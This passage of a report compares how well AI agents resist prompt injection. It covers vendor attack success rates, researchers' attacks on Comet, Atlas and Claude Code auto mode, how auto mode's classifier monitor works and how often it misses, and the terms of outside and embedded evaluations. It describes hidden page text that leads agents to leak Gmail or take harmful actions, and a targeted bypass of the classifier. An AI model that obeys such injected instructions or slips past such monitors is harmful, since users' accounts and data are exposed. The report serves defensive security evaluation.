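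The comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much better, because Anthropic tried the same 1,130 attacks on both. Attacks were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against Sol, and a single attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic published this result about its own model, which is a reason for caution. But OpenAI reports a worse figure for Sol than Anthropic does, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated Sol's vulnerability. Another reason for caution is that Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, and Opus 5 might do worse against attacks written specifically for it.

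Anthropic's card also includes a figure for Meta's Muse Spark, which at 16.5% was the most robust model from another company, but that result comes from a competitor of Meta. Anthropic listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because contestants had attacked that model while developing the benchmark's attacks.

Google researchers have since published absolute rates for a newer model. In the study of agent swarms described earlier, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in 66% of scenarios over 320 queries. This figure is far more informative than "increased resistance", but it isn't directly comparable with the other results because the study used its own attackers and scenarios.

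Leading developers' reporting has converged only in part. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on an outside benchmark, count repeated attempts and give attack success rates, but they differ in which attacks they include and whether safeguards are on. There is no similar common approach for browsers, where Anthropic found its model weakest in May.

Results also go out of date quickly and differ within a product family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from OpenAI's October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.79% on OpenAI's test of indirect attacks. If the test was the same, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra. Astra now has a successor, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt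 injection* gives Claude Fable 5 an attack success rate of 2.8% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, but Anthropic's leading model is now Fable 5.2. The older figures are weak evidence about either replacement.

### Whether resistance has improved

Attack success rates show whether models have become harder to hijack only when the models are compared on the same test. If the test changes, newer models can appear easier to hijack than older ones. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards on an earlier browser test, and later reported 31.5% for Opus 4.8. But the later figure came from a harder test, which Anthropic introduced because the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was close to zero on its previous automated browser test.

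Anthropic's last two Opus cards allow a fairer comparison because the Opus 4.8 results are identical in both, which suggests that the tests did not change. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards and with extended reasoning, followed by the number of scenarios broken.

| Surface | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.34% (24 of 40) | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) |
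| Computer use | 0.46% (1 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 40.0% (101 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces, though in computer use it only matched Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledged a slight regression in coding with safeguards on, but considered Opus 4.8 a better compromise between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

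The browser improvement is the most striking, and it probably reflects more than the age of the attacks. The red-teamers wrote them for Opus 4.7, so they should work less well on later models, but they still succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8. Opus 5's low rate therefore suggests that it is harder to hijack.

Newer models can also score worse than older ones. Without safeguards, Mythos 5's browser rate was about five times the earlier Mythos Preview's 5.9%. The increase could be due to a change in the model or to the move to testing it inside Cowork.

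OpenAI's results show the same mixture of progress and standstill. On Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks had a 20.0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, barely lower than the 20.8% against GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on Sol. The success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% on OpenAI's version of the benchmark and from 3.77% to 0.21% on the GPT-Red test. The drop on the Gray Swan benchmark is better evidence because the attacks came from outside OpenAI.

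In the best-known result of 2026, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder took as a sign that browser injection might be solved. This result depends on auto mode and reflects it more than Opus 5 itself. With auto mode on, Anthropic found one successful attack in 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 and none against Mythos 5, although both models are easy to hijack without safeguards. This is good evidence that the extra layers stop attacks of this kind and can protect a weak model about as well as a strong one.

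Even for similar attacks, zero out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of about 2.3% of scenarios. The attacks also date from Opus 4.7, and Anthropic doesn't describe trying to redesign them to get past auto mode. The contest for Opus 4.8 did let people attack that model directly, though without its safeguards. Anthropic planned another contest for Opus 5 but was still setting it up when it published the zero result.

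## Three agent products attacked after launch

Once an agent is on sale, outsiders can attack it and compare the results with its maker's claims. Attackers succeeded against three well-known products after launch, and buyers had very different evidence about the security of each when it launched. Perplexity had published no security evaluation of its Comet browser. OpenAI released its Atlas browser with a warning that prompt injection was an unsolved problem. Anthropic published several experiments, some by outside firms, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

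### Perplexity Comet

Comet is a web browser with an assistant that can read pages, click and type for the user. To use its advanced features, people must let Perplexity view their screens, send email, see their contacts and change their calendars, according to PPC Land. Anyone who hijacks the assistant can therefore do a lot of damage.

In July 2025, Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the rival browser company Brave, found a way for a stranger to take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, reports that the user only had to ask for a summary of a page where the stranger had left a comment. The paper traces the flaw to Comet giving the page's text to its language model without separating it from the user's request.

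Brave, a competitor of Perplexity, reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix two days later. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. On August 13, Brave's tests suggested that Perplexity had solved the problem, and on August 20 Brave published the details. Further tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

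Two more reports followed in October. LayerX, a security company, showed that a single malicious link could expose data in applications Comet could reach, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025). ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes how hidden text could make Comet show phishing links, and adds that Perplexity later raised its classification of the flaw. Brave, LayerX and ActiveFence all had a commercial interest in the subject, but Perplexity acted on at least two of the three reports.

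On October 22, 2025, Perplexity's security team wrote that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry". By then, researchers had been publishing attacks on Comet for two months.

### The audit nobody knew about

Perplexity commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit Comet before its launch, and the audit took place in April 2025. At the end of that year, Staufer and colleagues could find no published safety evaluation of Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the audit.

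The testers first mapped how data moved between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and which of the assistant's tools could transfer it. They used the map to look for attacks and built five that worked. Each sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server after the user asked for a summary of a web page. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the same account that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

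So the lack of a published test doesn't mean that no test was done. But the audit's results would not have reassured a buyer who saw them. About three months after the audit, Brave found an attack that began with the same ordinary request for a summary and also read the user's Gmail. Perplexity may have blocked the five attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, or a later change to Comet may have reintroduced it. Either way, Polley's statement is true if "these gaps" means the five attacks.

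Trail of Bits gives no success rates and describes no retest, so its account doesn't establish which explanation is right. It does show how little one blocked attack proves. One of the five attacks worked in its rough first draft, but when the testers tidied up the wording, the agent recognized the message as fraudulent. If they had started with the tidy version, they would have recorded a pass.

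Perplexity had prepared for Comet's launch more carefully than outsiders could tell, and its preparations included testing. A buyer in July 2025 would still have been right to be cautious about the product.

### ChatGPT Atlas

Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, has an agent mode that can click and type in the user's browser. OpenAI told users at launch that attackers would try to hijack the agent and that nobody had solved this problem. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, described several precautions (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Users could choose a logged-out mode, which gave the agent no access to their accounts, and a "Watch Mode" was meant to keep them alert while the agent worked on sensitive sites.

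Some of these precautions may have resulted from the attacks on Comet. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. He is describing his own team's influence, but Brave had recommended in August that browsers keep agents away from users' logged-in accounts unless a task requires them, and logged-out mode makes that possible.

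People posted successful prompt injections against Atlas within days of its release. When Fortune asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to what Stuckey had already written. It had little to retract, because the attacks were consistent with Stuckey's warning that attacks may succeed. The warning gave users a good reason not to let the agent use a bank account unsupervised. But users couldn't judge the size of the risk from it, since it would have been equally true if a competent attack worked once in two attempts or once in a thousand.

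OpenAI described its own later findings in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025). It had trained the automated attacker mentioned earlier by rewarding successful attacks. The attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and it learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Most earlier automated attackers had produced only simple failures, such as a single wrong action.

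The attacker found a new class of attacks and used some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the model to resist such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released the update to all Atlas users.

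OpenAI found these attacks before it had seen criminals use them, which is what a vendor's own testing should do. By then, people had used Atlas for up to two months while it was vulnerable to attacks that human testers had missed. OpenAI had warned of that possibility at launch, but a statement that experts had thoroughly tested Atlas would have misled users.

OpenAI gave no attack success rate from before or after the update, so it is unclear how much the update helped. The company hopes that finding and fixing attacks in this way will "materially reduce real-world risk over time". Outsiders would need at least two measurements from the same test to check that.

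OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and asked users to stay logged out when possible, check what they are confirming, and give the agent specific tasks instead of telling it to do whatever their email requires. The advice about specific tasks fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that vague instructions make attacks easier. But an agent can't answer email while logged out, and Anthropic has since published evidence that people mostly don't read the confirmations they are asked to check.

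### How auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask for approval before it edited a file or ran most commands. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are harmless, but the company suspects that many users approve them without reading. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval requests switched off.

Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check. Anthropic released it in March 2026 as an optional preview. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic promised less risk than running with no checks, warned that some risk would remain, and recommended using it in an isolated environment.

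Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check's two layers. A probe scans web pages, files and other outside text before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. Then a second language model, the classifier, reviews the agent's proposed actions, except routine ones such as reading files or editing them within the project. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

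Anthropic designed the classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not outside text or the agent's explanations. A malicious web page therefore can't pass text directly to the classifier, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to influence it. But the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the agent decides to cancel a job on a server, for instance, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

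Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch agents that overstep while trying to help or that make honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. It expected the classifier to stop hijacked agents too. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

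The classifier would have caught more with only the first of its two stages, which missed 6.6% of the 52 cases. But that stage also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would have made Claude Code tiresome to use. The second stage rechecks whatever the first one blocks, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

Anthropic was frank about these results. It called 17% "the honest number" and said that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checked every action.

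### "Pretty much mitigated every attack"

In July 2026 Simon Willison interviewed two members of the Claude Code team on stage, and published the transcript in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). He asked how to run Claude Code safely, given the danger of prompt injection. Cat Wu, a product lead, recommended auto mode. She said that Anthropic had hired many red-teamers, had dealt with every issue they found, and had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

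Willison called this a big claim. Wu promised to publish the evidence and partly withdrew the statement, saying, "It doesn't catch 100% of things." She said that for the main risks, including prompt injection, auto mode was still far safer than the average human reviewer.

These statements need different kinds of evidence. Anthropic could go through a list to show that it had dealt with every issue its testers found. A claim about "every attack" includes attacks that nobody has tried yet, so no list could establish it. The comparison with human reviewers requires an experiment, and Anthropic published one a few weeks later.

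### The August 2026 evidence

On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It concluded from four lines of evidence that auto mode was at least as safe as manual review.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

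Combining auto mode with a review of every action would have helped little, at least with reviewers like these testers. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had less at stake than most developers, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have hurt them. But developers would have to be several times more careful to close the gap, and the 97% approval rate gives little reason to think they are. Willison, who had doubted Wu's claim, accepted this comparison.

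The study compared auto mode with a poor form of human review, in which people face dozens of small decisions while trying to do something else. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work and 3% of requests to approve a single action. Plans and single actions differ in many ways, so these rates don't measure attention, but they suggest that people judge an agent's work more critically when it asks them fewer and larger questions.

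Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Actions that caused serious harm and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence comes from real work, but it is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not have flagged both kinds equally often.

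Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

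Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks include the ones Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the miss rate for unseen attacks alone may be higher. The improvement on attacks that Apollo kept back is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fit the classifier to examples it had seen. However, Anthropic doesn't mention Apollo revising its attacks to beat the improved classifier, as a determined attacker would.

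Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. With auto mode on, all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models failed, though the true success rate on new scenarios could still be as high as 4%. In the same test, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the coding agent Codex with a comparable safeguard.

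The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. With every check switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could then have prevented two successes at most, and a far worse classifier might have done the same.

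The test is more informative about OpenAI's safeguard than about Claude's. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without the safeguard and 5.83% with it, so it stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Measuring Claude's safeguard in a similar way would require attacks that often succeed against the model alone.

Anthropic disclosed the origin of the attacks and the 0.09% figure. It also warned that the results mostly measure the underlying models, because Trajectory Labs had left out the protections built into the companies' own browser extensions. It said auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But the announcement did not repeat the advice from March to run auto mode in an isolated environment.

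Thariq Shihipar, the other team member at Willison's interview, said online that Anthropic should have called the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". But Willison, who coined the term "lethal trifecta", wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result, and described one kind of attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

### A targeted attack, and Anthropic's reply

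Weeks after the change, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He tried three versions of a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, five times each.

Five attempts per version are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The percentages mean three or four successes for each version, or 10 or 11 out of 15 in total, which is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%. The results do rule out a rate near zero for this attack. Rehberger considers them representative of a motivated attacker, but not comprehensive.

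Rehberger's figures are consistent with the zero success rate from Trajectory Labs, which averaged over many attacks written for another model, while he measured one attack he had built for this product. His success rate shows that one skilled person could find an attack that worked more often than not, a possibility the 720 failed attempts did not reveal. It doesn't measure how likely a typical malicious page is to hijack Claude Code.

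Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. He paraphrased the company as calling it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". The Next Web found no public response from Anthropic, but the company similarly says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

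### Which claims survive

Rehberger's attack contradicts Wu's statement that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack" if she meant attacks in general. It is consistent with her immediate concession that auto mode doesn't catch everything. It is also consistent with her narrower statement that Anthropic had dealt with every issue its testers found, because the attack came later and from someone else. Shihipar's remark about the lethal trifecta was hardly a formal claim, but if it is read as one, the attack is a counterexample.

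The published test results all stand, including Trajectory Labs' record of no successes in 720 attempts. But Rehberger's report changes how much a buyer should infer from that result. Before the report, someone might have taken the result as a sign that injection against Claude Code had become impractical.

The comparison with human approval also still holds in the form Anthropic tested, where auto mode caught far more of the clearly dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Rehberger didn't test whether people approving each action would have stopped his attack. Many would probably have let it through, since they rarely refuse anything.

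But Wu had also said that auto mode was much safer than a human reviewer against prompt injection in particular. None of the August evidence tests that directly. The 1,053 testers saw obviously dangerous commands, with no attacker trying to make them look innocent. Trajectory Labs used injections but compared AI systems with each other, not with people. Wu may well be right, and an experiment could test this by showing human reviewers and the classifier the same disguised attacks.

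The comparison also doesn't cover developers who read every command carefully. Anthropic had conceded in March that such developers might be safer without auto mode, and the August study doesn't contradict that because it measured what people usually do.

### Security boundaries and best-effort features

Anthropic's reply to Rehberger depends on a distinction security engineers often make between a security boundary and a best-effort feature. A security boundary is a protection the vendor commits to keeping intact, so any way through it counts as a flaw to fix. With a best-effort feature, the vendor tries to stop as many attacks as it can but expects some to get through.

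Claude Code has both permission modes and isolation. Anthropic explains in its documentation that permission modes, including auto mode, decide whether Claude asks before it acts. The sandbox and other forms of isolation limit what an action can reach. If auto mode's classifier wrongly approves a command that sends files to a stranger, a sandbox without network access still stops the files from leaving. Getting out of the sandbox would require finding a flaw in it.

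The same documentation has a smaller example. If a user tells Claude in conversation not to publish any code, the classifier will block attempts to do so. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so it may lose the instruction when Claude Code shortens a long session. For "a hard guarantee", Anthropic tells users to write a rule that denies the action, though in one optional mode Claude can run commands in forms that such rules don't match.

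Vendors have good reasons not to call a classifier a security boundary. A vendor that knows its classifier misses 7% of a set of test attacks can't honestly promise that no attack will get past it. If Anthropic treated every successful injection as a flaw, it would be promising fixes it may not be able to deliver. Perplexity treated the injection Brave reported as a flaw and changed Comet within two days, but that fix and the next were both incomplete.

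The weakness in Anthropic's position is that most users will not know which kind of protection they have. The August announcement said that no attack had succeeded in an independent evaluation, and the documentation said that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Both statements were true, but a developer who had read only the announcement would probably have expected Anthropic to treat a working attack as something to fix.

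Anthropic's security page also says users are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval", which is hard to do in auto mode because most commands run without anyone's approval. Users can still limit what the agent can reach before they run it, and the page recommends using a virtual machine when the agent deals with outside web services.

This matters more now that auto mode is a default. The people who tried it in March had chosen it, and had at least been advised to isolate it. Since August, many have had it because they never changed a setting. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. The exception is organizations that have set up their accounts to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, whose sessions start with manual approval.

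On October 22, 2026, after Rehberger's report, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. It said it had used findings from the tests before the August change to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but noted that the data in its August announcement applied only to Claude Code. The update included no figures for the other apps.

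Many people who use those apps are probably not programmers and have never set up a sandbox. Rehberger advises relying on isolation and control of network access, regardless of the classifier's output. In August, Willison had similarly resolved to look for productive ways to run agents without giving them data or tools that could do harm. Only Anthropic can apply most of that advice for users of the other apps.

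## Who tests from outside and how independent they are

Brave's engineers and Johann Rehberger attacked Comet and Claude Code on their own initiative and decided for themselves what to publish. Trail of Bits, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs tested the same products at the vendors' request. People call all of this independent testing, so a buyer can learn little from the phrase about who could limit a test or keep its results private. The table compares the usual terms of five kinds of outside testing, though individual agreements vary.

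| Form | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Tester's access | Do attacks adapt? | Who may publish | Retest after changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned evaluation | Vendor, by contract | Vendor | Anything from a login to full design details | If the contract allows time for it | Usually the vendor | If the vendor pays again |
| Bug bounty | Vendor's rules | Vendor, for each accepted flaw | Same as a customer's | Yes | Researcher, often after the vendor agrees | Possible at any time, never assured |
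| Public competition | Organizer and sponsors | Sponsors, often including developers | Simulated agents, sometimes with visible reasoning | Yes | Organizer | Only in a new round |
| Government institute | Institute, by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | Public models, sometimes unreleased ones | Often | Institute or developer | Sometimes |
| Embedded evaluator | Negotiated | Developer, or the evaluator's own funders | Internal models, records and some staff | They can | Evaluator, after redactions | Possible while the agreement lasts |

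### Commissioned evaluations and bug bounties

The value of a commissioned evaluation depends mostly on the contract. Testers may get the design documents, several weeks, and permission to switch safeguards off for comparison, or only a login and three days. OpenAI describes its outside evaluations as open-ended work in which each team applies its own methods, but its examples for GPT-5 are mostly about dangerous capabilities and deception, not third parties hijacking a product.

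The vendor usually controls the report as well. Trail of Bits found five working attacks on Comet in April 2025, and the public learned of them in 2026. Many contracts include a retest to check that the flaws the testers found were fixed, but the retest doesn't check whether the next version has new ones.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. Bounty hunters earn nothing by going easy on a product, and they attack the version that customers use, including after updates. The weakness is that the vendor defines what counts as a flaw. Google's bounty for its AI products, launched in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 for attacks that make a product change a victim's account or data, but excludes jailbreaks. That scope is sensible for a buyer worried about prompt injection. But Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed when he hijacked Claude Code,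 and a bounty that applied the same standard would not pay for his attack. A vendor could then truthfully report that its bounty program had no open flaws while a known attack still worked.

Bounties also record successful attacks but not the number of attempts. A researcher who spends a week on a product and fails has nothing to report, so a lack of reports may mean that the product is secure, that the prizes are too small, or that nobody has tried.

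### The Gray Swan competitions

Competitions do count successful attacks. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran the largest public contest of this kind up to that time, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents built on leading models, in 44 simulated settings. An attack succeeded if it made an agent break a rule of its deployment, for example by opening data it was not allowed to access.

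More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every agent broke at least once.

Contestants could attack as the agent's user or through content that the agent read, so the total includes both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Zou and colleagues report that attacks through outside content worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Both rates are above the overall 3.4%, so they must be based on fewer than the full 1.8 million attacks, but the gap between them is large. The rate for outside content is the relevant one for a buyer of an email assistant.

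Gray Swan then collected some of the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. The benchmark was a hard test because its attacks had already worked, but anyone can reuse a successful attack.

Dziemian and colleagues analyzed the successor contest, which drew more than 250,000 attempts and covered only attacks through outside content. Contestants again broke every model. They succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, almost the same as the 3.4% in 2025, but the two rates measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that a year of work on defenses achieved nothing. The later contest usually required the agent to hide the harmful action from the user, which made success harder, and it left out direct attacks, which had worked less often. The models and scenarios were also new. The best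 model's rate fell from 1.5% in the first contest to 0.5% in the second, which suggests progress, but the differences between the contests make that comparison unreliable too.

Running the same attacks on several models gives better evidence of progress, and by that measure progress has been uneven. On the benchmark developed from the second contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5, but GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on Sol.

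Attacks from old contests soon stop working, as Kurakin and colleagues found with recent Gemini models, so progress also has to be measured with new attackers. An organizer could enter the same old model in every new contest to tell whether defenses have improved or the attackers are weaker. If attackers break the old model as often as before but the new models less often, the new models are harder to hijack.

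Contestants have good reason to try hard because they win money by succeeding. In Anthropic's contest for Opus 4.8, they didn't know whose model they were attacking, so they couldn't favor a company. The organizers have closer ties to the developers. Gray Swan sells testing to AI companies, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the second contest's paper. Those ties could influence the choice of scenarios or the definition of success more easily than they could influence the counts. The results so far don't look lenient, since contestants broke every sponsor's model in both contests.

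### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are financially independent of developers but rely on them to voluntarily grant access to unreleased or closed systems.

The two institutes helped run the second Gray Swan contest and published an analysis of it. CAISI has also tested a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, a predecessor of OpenAI's current agents. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack that worked about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

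That attack needed both a software flaw and a model that could be manipulated, so a test of the language model alone would have missed it, and an ordinary penetration test might have too. CAISI's early access had helped its engineers understand how the product was built. The case also shows the value of testers who don't accept a vendor's first answer.

Neither institute needs permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in American companies outselling Chinese ones. A reader might therefore want another laboratory to repeat the comparison, which is possible because the DeepSeek model is public.

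Government institutes usually test a handful of leading models and a few prominent products, but they won't get to the thousands of business agents that other companies build on those models.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outsiders had usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Testers given only the model can't examine the monitoring and procedures around it, which many risks depend on as much as on the model itself.

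Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessment results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees use Anthropic's equipment and have about the same access as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

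These terms were soon put into practice when, on November 5, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR describes Anthropic's right to redact in this assessment as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than a few set categories.

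A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Readers of the METR report therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the redacted evidence, but they know that evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it. Buyers learn much less from Salesforce's attestation for Agentforce, which contains no findings.

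OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. They publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove other non-public information. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee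 of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six evaluators for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

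Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees help testers find out what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

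Even full access would not settle whether a model can be hijacked, because most of these evaluators are studying something else. Apollo is looking for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior, and METR plans to examine misbehavior during a large training run. A model could pass all three assessments and still forward a user's bank statements because a stranger's email contained instructions to do so.

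The consulting company Accenture has a task closer to a buyer's concerns. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists attacking models and testing their safeguards as part of Accenture's work. But Accenture's independence is also easier to question. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years.

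Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's fees. Its operational independence is harder to claim because its own developers rely on Claude Code. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't exist yet. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators.

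### What a certificate covers

Most business buyers will never see a report from METR or Accenture. They are far more likely to see a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is the only required category, and the company can add others, such as confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The auditor might check, for instance, that the company disabled former employees' passwords on time and that someone reviewed each code change. The company describes its own system and chooses the controls it believes meet the criteria.

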